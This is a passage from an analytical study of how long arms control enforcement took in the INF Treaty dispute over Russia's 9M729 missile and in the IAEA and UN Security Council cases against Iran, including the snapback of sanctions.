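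Those analysts had little other information. In The Moscow Times (2017), the American expert Jeffrey Lewis guessed that the missile was a longer-range version of the 9M728, a lawful Iskander missile, and could fly about 2,000 km. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, was fairly confident that Russia had not committed "a blatant, deliberate violation". If Coats was right about the tests, Podvig was too generous to Russia, but nobody had yet published the account that might have changed his mind.

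Coats released that account 52 months after the finding. The Diplomat (2018) suggested that the testing method partly explained why the Obama administration had not published conclusive evidence. There may have been no single test that proved a violation. To persuade outsiders, Washington would have had to show enough about both kinds of flight to prove that they used the same missile, which would probably have exposed more of its intelligence than a photograph of a radar would have.

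### Russia's defence

On 26 November 2018 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov called the American claims "fabrications". He said the 9M729 was an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M system, and that it had flown less than 480 km when Russia launched it at its maximum range on 18 September 2017.

That flight could not settle the matter, because a short flight does not show whether the missile could have gone further. The treaty defined range as how far a missile could fly before running out of fuel, so fuel tank size and engine efficiency mattered more than where one missile landed. Ryabkov's figure also did not address the charge about earlier flights from a fixed launcher.

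The 2018 article in The Moscow Times had proposed testing the Russian claim by letting American experts examine a missile, particularly its fuel tanks, under procedures worked out in the commission. Russia could hide sensitive details unrelated to range. At a meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats offered to display the missile and show that it could not reach a prohibited range. In return, the United States would show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles.

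The United States refused. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's senior arms control official, said that an inspection could not "confirm the distance that missile can travel" and that Russia had to destroy the system. Measuring the tank could have narrowed the disagreement, so the United States gave up some information by refusing. But inspectors would also have needed to know that the missile they were shown was the one Russia had tested, and Russia would not discuss the tests.

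Eight days later, Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. Russian officers said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than the 9M728 because of a larger warhead and guidance system, and that these did not increase its range. American and NATO officials stayed away and dismissed the event as public relations. Observers could learn at most the missile's outer dimensions from a closed canister, but the disagreement was about how much of that length held fuel.

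### The charges against the United States

Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty. Russia Matters lists complaints about rocket boosters, armed drones and a naval cruise-missile launcher that the United States had installed on land. Coats called Russia's countercharges false.

The complaint about boosters was the weakest. The United States used them in tests, and Article VII(12) allowed either side to launch rockets that would otherwise count as banned missiles if it used them only to test other objects. The boosters had to use existing types of stage, different from those of the missiles the treaty eliminated, and had to be launched only from a limited number of fixed launchers at declared sites.

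Drones were a harder case. The treaty banned ground-launched cruise missiles that delivered weapons over the prohibited ranges, and it defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift to stay up for most of its flight. An armed drone could fit that description. The definition doesn't mention a return flight, though one can argue that returning is what distinguishes a drone from a missile.

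The launcher complaint concerned the Mk-41, which American warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles and other weapons. The United States had installed a version at a missile defence site in Romania to fire interceptors, a use the treaty allowed. Article VII classed a launcher as a cruise-missile launcher once its type had contained, launched or been tested with a ground-launched cruise missile. A Tomahawk fired from a ship did not count. This wording favoured the Americans, but it did not prove that they could never load a Tomahawk in Romania.

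Later events made the Russian worry look more reasonable. After the treaty ended, the US Army built Typhon, a ground-based system that uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can launch Tomahawks (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). Typhon needs its own supporting ground equipment, so it does not show that the launchers in Romania broke the treaty. And none of the three complaints would have made the 9M729 legal.

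### From sanctions to withdrawal

By October 2016 Russia was producing more missiles than a test programme would need. It apparently deployed the first operational unit that December, a month after the commission met. American newspapers reported the deployment in early 2017. James Mattis, the incoming defence secretary, told senators that the violation would not give Russia "significant military advantage" but could undermine other arms control agreements.

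The United States took its first punitive measures on 8 December 2017, 41 months after the finding and about a year after the first deployment. The Trump administration announced economic measures against organisations that had helped develop and build the missile. It also began research on an American ground-launched missile, which the treaty allowed as long as the missile was not tested, and promised to stop both efforts if Russia complied.

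Ten months later, on 20 October 2018, President Donald Trump changed course and announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing the Russian violation and the growing missile forces of China, which had never joined it. On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach, a step that Reagan had avoided over Krasnoyarsk. Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance and said that the United States would not test, produce or deploy banned missiles in the meantime.

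The ultimatum was a weak test of whether pressure could work. Trump had already said he wanted to leave the treaty, and destroying the 9M729 would have done nothing about China's missiles, so Russian leaders could reasonably have doubted that compliance would save it. But they had also shown no sign of complying in the previous five years, when American officials still said they wanted to keep the treaty.

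On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice of withdrawal that Article XV required. Russia suspended its participation the same day. The notice period was the only fixed wait the treaty imposed during the dispute.

| Date | Event | Months since first charge |
|---|---|---|
| About 2008 | Flight tests and first American concerns | About 60 before |
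| Late 2011 | Administration begins informing Congress | About 18 before |
| May 2013 | First charge | 0 |
| July 2014 | US finding | 14 |
| November 2016 | First commission session on the missile | 42 |
| December 2016 | Apparent first deployment | 43 |
| Late 2017 | United States names the missile | About 54 |
| December 2017 | First economic measures and second session | 55 |
| October 2018 | Trump announces withdrawal | 65 |
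| December 2018 | 60-day ultimatum | 67 |
| February 2019 | Both sides suspend the treaty | 69 |
| August 2019 | Treaty ends | 75 |

About eight years passed between the first American concerns and the first deployment. If breakout means fielding one unit, the United States responded too late, because it took more than nine years. If breakout means fielding a militarily useful force, the deadline was later, since Russia had "multiple battalions" only by late 2018. The December 2017 measures would then have come in time, but they did not stop the deployment.

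### The missile after the treaty

Russia kept the 9M729 and went on deploying it. American officials told allies in 2019 that Russia had four battalions of the missile, and Liang noted that it may since have formed a fifth. After the United States withdrew from the treaty, President Vladimir Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the ranges it had banned in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO governments rejected this moratorium because Russia had already deployed the 9M729.

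In October 2020 Putin offered inspections to show that no 9M729s were in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In return, he wanted inspections of the American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. The United States said in January 2022 that it was willing to discuss limits on missiles like the 9M729, but it left the wider talks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month.

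On 4 August 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium. According to TASS, the ministry blamed the approaching deployment of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific. Liang noted that it had pointed to Typhon's presence in the Philippines and Australia. The next day Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said there were "no longer any restrictions" (Sputnik News, *Russia Removes Restrictions on Deploying Ground-Based Missiles*, 2025).

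By then Russia may already have used the missile in war. Ukraine's foreign minister told Reuters that Russia had launched it at Ukraine twice in 2022 and another 23 times from August to October 2025. A Ukrainian law enforcement source reported at least four more launches on 17 February 2026, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*. Lewis and analysts at Janes, a defence intelligence company, examined photographs of debris, some of it marked "9M729", and thought it very probably came from the missile. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken, and the Russian Defence Ministry did not comment.

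Ukrainian prosecutors said one of these missiles killed five people near Lviv on 5 October 2025 after flying more than 1,200 km. That is at least two and a half times the maximum range Ryabkov gave in 2018. Russia could have modified the missile after the treaty ended, so the flight does not prove what the earlier version could do. But it fits the American account much better than the Russian one.

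## How long did it take to find Iran in noncompliance?

The IAEA has twice found Iran in non-compliance with its nuclear inspection agreement. The first finding came in September 2005, 37 months after Iranian exiles exposed two secret nuclear sites. The second came in June 2025, 76 months after inspectors took the samples that started the investigation. The United States reached firm findings much faster, 19 months after it saw the Krasnoyarsk radar and 14 months after it first accused Russia over the 9M729. The IAEA took longer even though it has its own inspectors and a board that can decide by majority vote, which neither of the commissions in Geneva had.

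### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran's took effect in 1974. Each agreement requires the country to declare all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, keep records and let inspectors check them. Inspectors weigh and sample material, put seals on containers and review camera recordings. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, because work with uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later.

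A safeguards agreement does not limit how much uranium a country may enrich or how highly, so a declared enrichment plant is legal. A country breaches its agreement if it hides even a gram of uranium or keeps inspectors from checking what it has declared.

Inspectors report problems to the IAEA's director general, who reports to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member governments and usually holds five regular meetings a year. It can find a country in non-compliance by a simple majority of the votes cast, so abstentions do not count and no country has a veto. Article XII.C of the agency's statute then requires the Board to call on the country to remedy the non-compliance, and says the Board "shall report" it to the UN Security Council. As ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* observed, this wording is mandatory, but the Board has in practice decided for itself how long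 to wait. The article sets no deadline for making a finding or reporting one.

The report to the Council, usually called a referral, does not impose any penalty. The Council can discuss it, make demands, impose sanctions or do nothing. A binding decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can withdraw the agency's technical help or recommend suspending a country's privileges as a member, but suspension requires a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, where every member has a vote.

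### The sites exposed in August 2002

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The finding of noncompliance came 37 months later. American intelligence agencies may have known about Natanz before the revelation, so the time from first evidence to finding may have been longer.

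Building Natanz in secret was probably not a breach, because Iran's arrangements with the IAEA then required it to hand over a new plant's design only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. In February 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a country to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.

The breaches that inspectors found were older. In June 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general, reported that Iran had failed to declare uranium it imported in 1991, a detection lag of about 12 years. His November 2003 report described secret experiments in enriching uranium and separating plutonium, and recorded Iran's admission that it had been developing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for 18 years. He said he had no evidence so far that this work was part of a weapons programme.

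The Board deplored Iran's breaches on 26 November 2003 but did not call them non-compliance. It adopted four more resolutions in 2004 and another on 11 August 2005 (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2005). It found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions (IAEA, 2005).

The delay is hard to blame on the investigation, because the IAEA Board based its finding on evidence it had already had for 22 months. The Board ruled that Iran's failures "as detailed in GOV/2003/75" were non-compliance, and GOV/2003/75 is ElBaradei's report of November 2003.

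### Why the Board waited from 2003 to 2005

In October 2003 the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany flew to Tehran, where Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, give a full account of its past work and accept the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. In return, the three governments opposed sending the case to the Security Council while Iran kept its promises. The United States wanted a finding of noncompliance that November, but that would have obliged the Board to report Iran to the Security Council.

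The main argument for waiting was that the suspension mostly worked. Iran enriched no uranium at Natanz for more than two years, and inspectors saw more of its programme under the Protocol than they could have without it. A country that is not enriching uranium is not getting much closer to a bomb, so longer negotiations are less risky. The three governments could also threaten a referral only until they made one.

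Later events support that argument. In January 2006 Iran broke the IAEA's seals at Natanz to restart enrichment work. The Board referred the case the following month, and Iran responded by ending its voluntary use of the Protocol. The referral therefore left inspectors with less access than they had during the delay.

Critics of waiting could point out that Iran advanced its nuclear programme in the meantime. It resumed making centrifuge parts for several months in 2004, until a second agreement in Paris that November widened the suspension. It also finished a plant at Isfahan that converts uranium into the gas that centrifuges enrich. Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator, later told other officials that the calm created by the talks had helped Iran complete the plant. The statute's wording also supports the critics, because it contains no exception for promising negotiations.

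The talks failed because the two sides had different aims. The Europeans wanted "objective guarantees" that the programme was peaceful and pressed Iran to give up enrichment eventually, as Langenbach explained in an issue brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group. Iran insisted on its treaty right to peaceful nuclear energy. It restarted the Isfahan plant in August 2005, and the Board found Iran in noncompliance the following month.

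Waiting probably slowed Iran's enrichment more than it helped Iran's other nuclear work, because by 2005 Iran had a conversion plant but had not yet learned to run centrifuges in large numbers. However, waiting did not lead to a settlement, and it showed Iran that the Board would bargain over a finding.

Even then, the Board delayed the referral. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2005) reported the day after the vote that Iran could still avoid penalties by halting conversion and cooperating fully. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) rejected the finding as the result of pressure from "certain powers". It also stressed that the Board had split, which was true, but the statute does not require consensus.

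### From referral to settlement

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006. In March the Council issued a nonbinding statement. On 31 July it adopted Resolution 1696, which ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and gave it a month to comply. Iran refused, and on 23 December the Council imposed its first sanctions in Resolution 1737. These banned the supply of material and technology for enrichment and froze the assets of people and companies involved in the programme.

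| Date | Event | Months since exposure |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Exiles expose Natanz and Arak | 0 |
| June 2003 | IAEA reports the first failures | 10 |
| October 2003 | Iran agrees to suspend enrichment | 14 |
| November 2003 | IAEA report details the breaches | 15 |
| November 2004 | Paris agreement widens the suspension | 27 |
| August 2005 | Iran restarts uranium conversion | 36 |
| September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 37 |
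| February 2006 | Referral to the Security Council | 42 |
| July 2006 | First binding demand | 47 |
| December 2006 | First UN sanctions | 52 |
| July 2015 | Settlement | 155 |

The Council imposed sanctions ten months after the referral and five months after its binding demand, much faster than the 42 months the case had spent at the IAEA. But two thirds of the dispute, 103 months, came after the first sanctions. The Council tightened them in 2007, 2008 and 2010, but Iran kept adding centrifuges, going from a linked group of 164 that it was testing in early 2006 to nearly 20,000 installed by 2015.

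The dispute ended on 14 July 2015 with a new settlement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in which Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Iran could still enrich uranium within those limits, although the Council had been ordering it to stop for nine years.

### The uranium traces found in 2019

The second round began with documents that Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in early 2018. That September, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said publicly that a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district, was used to store nuclear equipment. IAEA inspectors took samples there in February 2019. The samples contained particles of processed uranium, although Iran had never declared any nuclear material at the site. The agency told the Board about the particles in November.

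| Date | Event | Months since sampling |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Inspectors take samples at Turquzabad | 0 |
| November 2019 | IAEA reports uranium particles | 9 |
| June 2020 | First Board resolution | 16 |
| June 2022 | Second resolution | 40 |
| November 2022 | Third resolution | 45 |
| June 2024 | Fourth resolution | 64 |
| November 2024 | Fifth resolution | 69 |
| June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 76 |
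| September 2026 | Referral to the Security Council | 91 |

The first resolution had some effect. Iran had been refusing to let inspectors into two other suspected sites, and it let them in within about three months of the vote. But the inspectors found more uranium, and Iran could not explain it to the agency's satisfaction.

The Board then passed no resolution for two years. Britain, France and Germany prepared one in March 2021 but dropped it because Iran had agreed to more technical talks and they hoped to revive the 2015 settlement, which the United States had left in 2018. Another long gap followed the third resolution. Iran promised the IAEA more cooperation in a joint statement of 4 March 2023, but by 2025 it had not fully kept that promise. As in 2003, governments held back when Iran made an offer. This time Iran was enriching uranium throughout, so the Board gained much less by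 waiting.

The last stage was fast. The fifth resolution asked the director general, Rafael Grossi, for a comprehensive report. He delivered it on 31 May 2025, and the Board found Iran in noncompliance 12 days later, on 12 June. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) lists the three opponents as China, Russia and Burkina Faso.

### What the 2025 finding rested on

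The finding concerned old nuclear work and Iran's failure to explain it. The IAEA Board relied in its resolution on Grossi's conclusion that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency believed all three were part of a secret, organised nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

Iran had kept leftovers of that programme at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, when it moved them. The agency did not know where they had gone, or whether they included nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both. Some uranium was also missing from the records of experiments at a Tehran laboratory between 1995 and 2000. Iran might have used it up, mixed it with declared material, or still have it outside inspection.

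The Board also cited Iran's conduct during the investigation. It accused Iran of scrubbing sites clean and giving explanations that were not technically credible. It also said Iran was refusing to follow modified Code 3.1, the rule on early notice of new plants, which Iran had accepted in 2003.

The formal ruling's two main findings were that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C, and that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The second finding does not establish that a diversion took place.

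The ruling did not concern Iran's most dangerous material, its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the June 2025 attacks, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. At 60%, that much uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg in the agency's "significant quantity" for a bomb. The stockpile broke the limits of the 2015 settlement, but it was lawful under the safeguards agreement because Iran had declared it and inspectors were checking it. The long investigation covered work that had ended two decades earlier, so it revealed little about how close Iran was to a bomb in 2025.

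### Iran's objections

Iran maintains that it has declared everything it had to, and has suggested that saboteurs could have left the particles. Its ambassador to the agency made the fullest legal case in September 2026, when the Board was about to refer the matter. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, argued that a finding of noncompliance needs credible, verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material.

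The point about diversion is accurate, but it does not refute the finding of noncompliance, because a country can break its safeguards agreement by hiding uranium that it never uses in a weapon. The Board had evidence of undeclared uranium at sites that Iran had cleaned.

Najafi's second objection is stronger. The Board closed its file on Iran's past nuclear work in December 2015, as part of the settlement, after a "final assessment" by the agency. Iran can fairly complain that the 2025 finding reopened a period the settlement had put aside. But inspectors sampled Turquzabad more than three years after the file closed, and closing it did not release Iran from declaring any material it still had.

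He also argued that war had made inspections impossible. He said the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a country to suspend an obligation when events make it impossible to carry out or fundamentally change the circumstances. That may excuse some of what Iran has done since June 2025, but it cannot excuse the failures in the original finding, because the Board voted before the war began.

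### The strikes and the delayed referral

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the vote, and the United States joined nine days later. An attack on that scale takes months to prepare, so the finding did not cause it, though it may have affected the timing. The main nuclear targets were enrichment plants that inspectors had been visiting, whereas the finding was about undeclared sites. The strikes were a response to Iran's nuclear programme as a whole, so they are hard to place in the timeline of this dispute.

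The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. In its resolution, it said only that it would "address the timing and content" of the report. It then made no report in September or November 2025, or in March or June 2026, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). In that joint statement, Britain, France, Germany and the United States called the report mandatory and said the Board had held it back to give Iran time to change course. By then, the four governments had concluded that more time was unlikely to help.

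In June 2026 the Board restated the finding by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. Its resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), noted that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared material for a year. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. The referral came 15 months after the original finding, compared with five months in the first round.

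The new referral may also achieve less than the earlier one. In 2006, Russia and China allowed the Security Council to impose sanctions. This time, both voted against the referral and joined Iran in a statement that it "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Either country can veto further measures. The referral does not itself add sanctions, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), and the earlier UN sanctions had already returned in September 2025 through a separate procedure.

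### What inspectors have seen since June 2025

The IAEA's inspectors stayed in Tehran throughout the June 2025 war. An Iranian law suspending cooperation took effect on 2 July, and two days later the agency withdrew the inspectors for their safety. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that by September they had been back to the Bushehr power reactor and the Tehran Research Reactor, which the attackers had not hit. On 9 September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* quotes Grossi as saying that the arrangement covered every facility in Iran and provided for reports on the bombed sites and the material there. But it set no dates for visits to those sites, and the European governments thought this was a serious gap.

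Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement when UN sanctions returned later that month. Inspectors still got into some facilities, and in November 2025 Grossi told the Board that they had checked many of the undamaged ones (IAEA, 2025). The Board passed a resolution the next day urging Iran to account for its enriched uranium, and Iran formally cancelled the arrangement (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025).

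A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers again hit nuclear facilities. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). Najafi said American attacks resumed three weeks after the signing. Inspectors did not enter any nuclear facility in Iran between the Board's June and September meetings.

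Inspectors did visit Bushehr from 12 to 15 September, just after the referral (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). But Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian fuel, so a visit there cannot show what happened to the highly enriched uranium. At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In a report of 13 November, he again could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. He suggested that Iran take "incremental steps" to let inspectors return (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

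The report also discussed the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, which Iran declared in June 2025 and inspectors have never seen. It is probably the plant that Iran's atomic energy organisation announced in reply to the Board's finding (UN Geneva, 2025). The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*.

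The agency aims to detect missing highly enriched uranium within a month, and by late November 2026 it had not checked Iran's for 17 months. Iran could not necessarily have used all of it, though. The agency believed that more than 200 kg was still at one site, and Davenport thought in 2025 that the strikes had blocked access to the stockpile by hitting the tunnel entrance at Isfahan. Iran would also need a working enrichment plant to bring the uranium to weapons grade, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three it was known to have. However, these are estimates about buried material that inspectors can't confirm from outside.

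Iran has some reason to fear for the safety of inspectors and staff at sites its enemies have bombed and may bomb again. But it could send the agency a written account of its uranium without letting anyone in. It has not done so, perhaps because it fears the information would help its enemies choose targets.

On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). By then the second round had been open for 93 months.

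## Did automatic sanctions speed up enforcement against Iran?

UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 through snapback, a procedure written into the 2015 nuclear deal so that no country could veto their return. On paper, sanctions could be restored 65 days after a formal complaint, but Britain, France and Germany took 2,083 days, or about 68 months. The last step took only the 30 days that the rules allowed, compared with ten months from referral to sanctions in 2006. But the whole process took longer than the first round, which had no automatic procedure and led to the first UN sanctions 52 months after the exposure of Natanz.

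### Turning the veto around

Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran broke the deal after the Security Council had lifted the old ones. The negotiators therefore made the Council vote on keeping the old sanctions lifted, so that any veto would restore them.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* sets out the procedure. A country in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another. If no member has proposed a resolution to continue the sanctions relief after ten days, the Council's president must propose one, and the Council must vote within 30 days of the notification. Unless the Council adopts such a resolution, six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

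The accuser could end sanctions relief without a majority or a formal finding by anyone else. Britain or France could do so alone by vetoing the resolution to continue the relief. Germany has no veto, so without help from a permanent member it would have needed at least seven of the 15 members to withhold support, leaving the resolution short of the required nine votes.

The accuser can also stop the process by telling the Council within the 30 days that the other side has resolved the issue. This gives the two sides a last month to negotiate before sanctions return by default. But using snapback was likely to end the deal, because Iran had stated on record that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments.

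### From complaint to sanctions in 65 days

An accuser was supposed to try the deal's dispute resolution mechanism (paragraphs 36 and 37) before going to the Council. Disputes went first to the Joint Commission, where Iran and the other participants met under an EU coordinator.

| Step | Time limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission tries to settle the complaint | 15 days | 15 days |
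| Foreign ministers consider it, an Advisory Board gives an opinion, or both | 15 days | 30 days |
| Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days | 35 days |
| Security Council decides after a notification | 30 days | 65 days |

The Advisory Board would have had three members, one from each side and one independent, and would have given a non-binding opinion. Its 15 days would not have lengthened the process, because it could work alongside the ministers or instead of them, and the deal calls the first two steps a "30-day process". Considering the board's opinion would have added five days, so the usual reading of 35 days before notification is right. *Iran* (2025), by the research group Security Council Report, gives the same figure. If nobody asked for a board, the total would be 30 days.

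The participants could extend the time for the Joint Commission and for the ministers by consensus. The deal did not limit the number or length of these extensions (*The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back*, Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2020). But the accuser also had to agree, so Iran could not prolong the process by itself. The E3 could refuse an extension and move to the next step.

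### A complaint left open for five years

The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although Iran was complying at the time. A year later Iran announced that it would stop meeting some of its commitments, and IAEA reports documented the breaches from July 2019 onward. These were easy to detect because Iran announced its main steps publicly.

In its fifth announcement, on 5 January 2020, Iran said it would no longer observe any of the deal's limits on its nuclear programme. The E3 triggered the mechanism nine days later. They had warned the previous November that they might, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. Davenport (2020) wrote in *Europe Seeks to Avoid UN Iran Sanctions* that the Trump administration had reportedly threatened a tariff on European car parts if the E3 did not trigger the mechanism, but that the E3 denied acting for that reason.

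Officials told Asharq Al-Awsat that it was unclear whether the first 15 days had started, because Iran had not formally recognised the process. VOA reported that Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief and the deal's coordinator, declined to confirm that they had. On 24 January, ten days after the complaint, Borrell announced in *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants* (2020) that the participants in the deal (the JCPOA) had agreed to take more time. In Tehran on 4 February, he said that the E3 had agreed to "continuously postponing the dates and time limits". If the participants had kept to those limits, sanctions could have returned on 19 March 2020.

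| Date | Event | Days since complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2020 | E3 trigger the mechanism | 0 |
| 24 January 2020 | Borrell extends the timeline | 10 |
| 20 August 2020 | United States tries to start snapback | 219 |
| 21 December 2020 | Foreign ministers meet | 342 |
| April 2021 | Talks on reviving the deal begin | About 450 |
| 8 August 2022 | Borrell presents a final text | 937 |
| 6 October 2023 | Borrell reports the complaint unresolved | 1,361 |
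| 28 August 2025 | E3 notify the Security Council | 2,053 |
| 27 September 2025 | Sanctions return | 2,083 |

The Joint Commission met in February, September and December 2020, according to *Dispute Resolution Mechanism (DRM)*, a record by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Iran made its own complaint in July about how the E3 were carrying out the deal, and Borrell extended the timeline for that one too. From April 2021 to August 2022, diplomats tried and failed to bring the United States back into the deal and Iran back into compliance. The E3 later said Iran had twice rejected workable texts.

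In September 2023 the E3 wrote to Borrell that the mechanism had not resolved Iran's breaches. He consulted the other participants and reported that the matter "remained unresolved". Instead of going to the Security Council, the Europeans kept sanctions they had promised to lift that October. This was a mild response, because it left Iran no worse off.

### The American attempt of August 2020

The UN arms embargo on Iran was due to expire in October 2020, and the Trump administration wanted to use snapback to keep it. On 20 August, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo sent the Security Council a notification to trigger snapback. The United States had left the deal two years earlier, but its lawyers argued that it could still do this because Resolution 2231 names it as one of the "JCPOA participants" and the Council had never amended that list.

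All of the other 14 Council members except the Dominican Republic disagreed and wrote to the Council's president that the United States had lost the right to use snapback when it withdrew, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). They included Britain, France and Germany, whose *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020) called the notification "incapable of having legal effect".

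The list of names gave the American argument some support, but a country that announces it is ending its participation in a deal is hard to describe as a participant. The resolution did not appoint anyone to settle the question, and in practice the president of the Council did. The presidency rotates monthly. Indonesia's ambassador, who held it in August, said he was "not in the position to take further action" because the Council had no consensus. Niger took over in September and stood by his answer, as The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020) reported.

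The Council therefore never voted on a resolution to continue the relief. If the notification was valid, sanctions should have returned anyway, because they return unless the Council adopts such a resolution. The United States declared that they were back, but almost no other government acted as if they were. Snapback could avoid a veto, but it still depended on other countries accepting that it had been triggered properly.

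### How Iran's breakout time shrank

Published estimates of Iran's breakout time usually cover only the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials generally estimate that building a usable weapon would then take several months to a year or more.

In 2015 the Obama administration estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months and said the deal would lengthen it to at least a year. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said in early 2021 that it had fallen to three or four months. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress it was about 12 days. Blinken estimated it at one or two weeks in July 2024, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency said in May 2025 that it was probably less than a week.

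These are all American government estimates, and the officials who gave them often had a policy to defend. But the IAEA's figures are consistent with them. The E3's notification letter compared the agency's reports of November 2019 and May 2025, between which Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew from 372 kg to more than 8,400 kg, over 40 times the deal's limit. Its highest enrichment level rose from 4.5% to 60%.

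The enrichment level matters most because the early stages of enrichment take most of the work. Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, enriching to 60% means removing about 988 of the other 993 atoms, and going on to 90% means removing only about four more. Centrifuge work is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but these counts show why a country with a large stock at 60% is so close to having weapons-grade material.

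A 65-day procedure could have finished well within the one-year breakout time that the deal was meant to guarantee. In early 2021, it could still have finished one or two months before breakout. By February 2023, the 30-day wait after a notification was more than twice as long as Kahl's estimate of the breakout time, so even if the E3 had skipped the mechanism, they could not have restored sanctions before Iran could produce enough material for a bomb.

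The comparison has limits. American intelligence agencies kept reporting that Iran had not decided to build a weapon, so the E3 were responding to a growing stockpile rather than to a breakout under way. Sanctions also cannot physically stop enrichment. They were meant to change Iran's calculations before a breakout, so the E3 needed to act, or convincingly threaten to, while Iran was still far from a bomb.

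The strikes of June 2025 made later estimates much less reliable, since inspectors could no longer count Iran's uranium or centrifuges.

### Why the E3 waited

Borrell said in February 2020 that the mechanism was meant to keep the deal alive and "to give time for negotiation". Iran was threatening to leave the deal and the Non-Proliferation Treaty if its case went to the Security Council. It was also still accepting IAEA inspections, which the E3 did not want to lose. Davenport suggested that the E3 might be buying time until the American election that November, because the Democratic candidates wanted to rejoin the deal. Joe Biden won, and the talks that followed gave the E3 a reason to wait until the summer of 2022.

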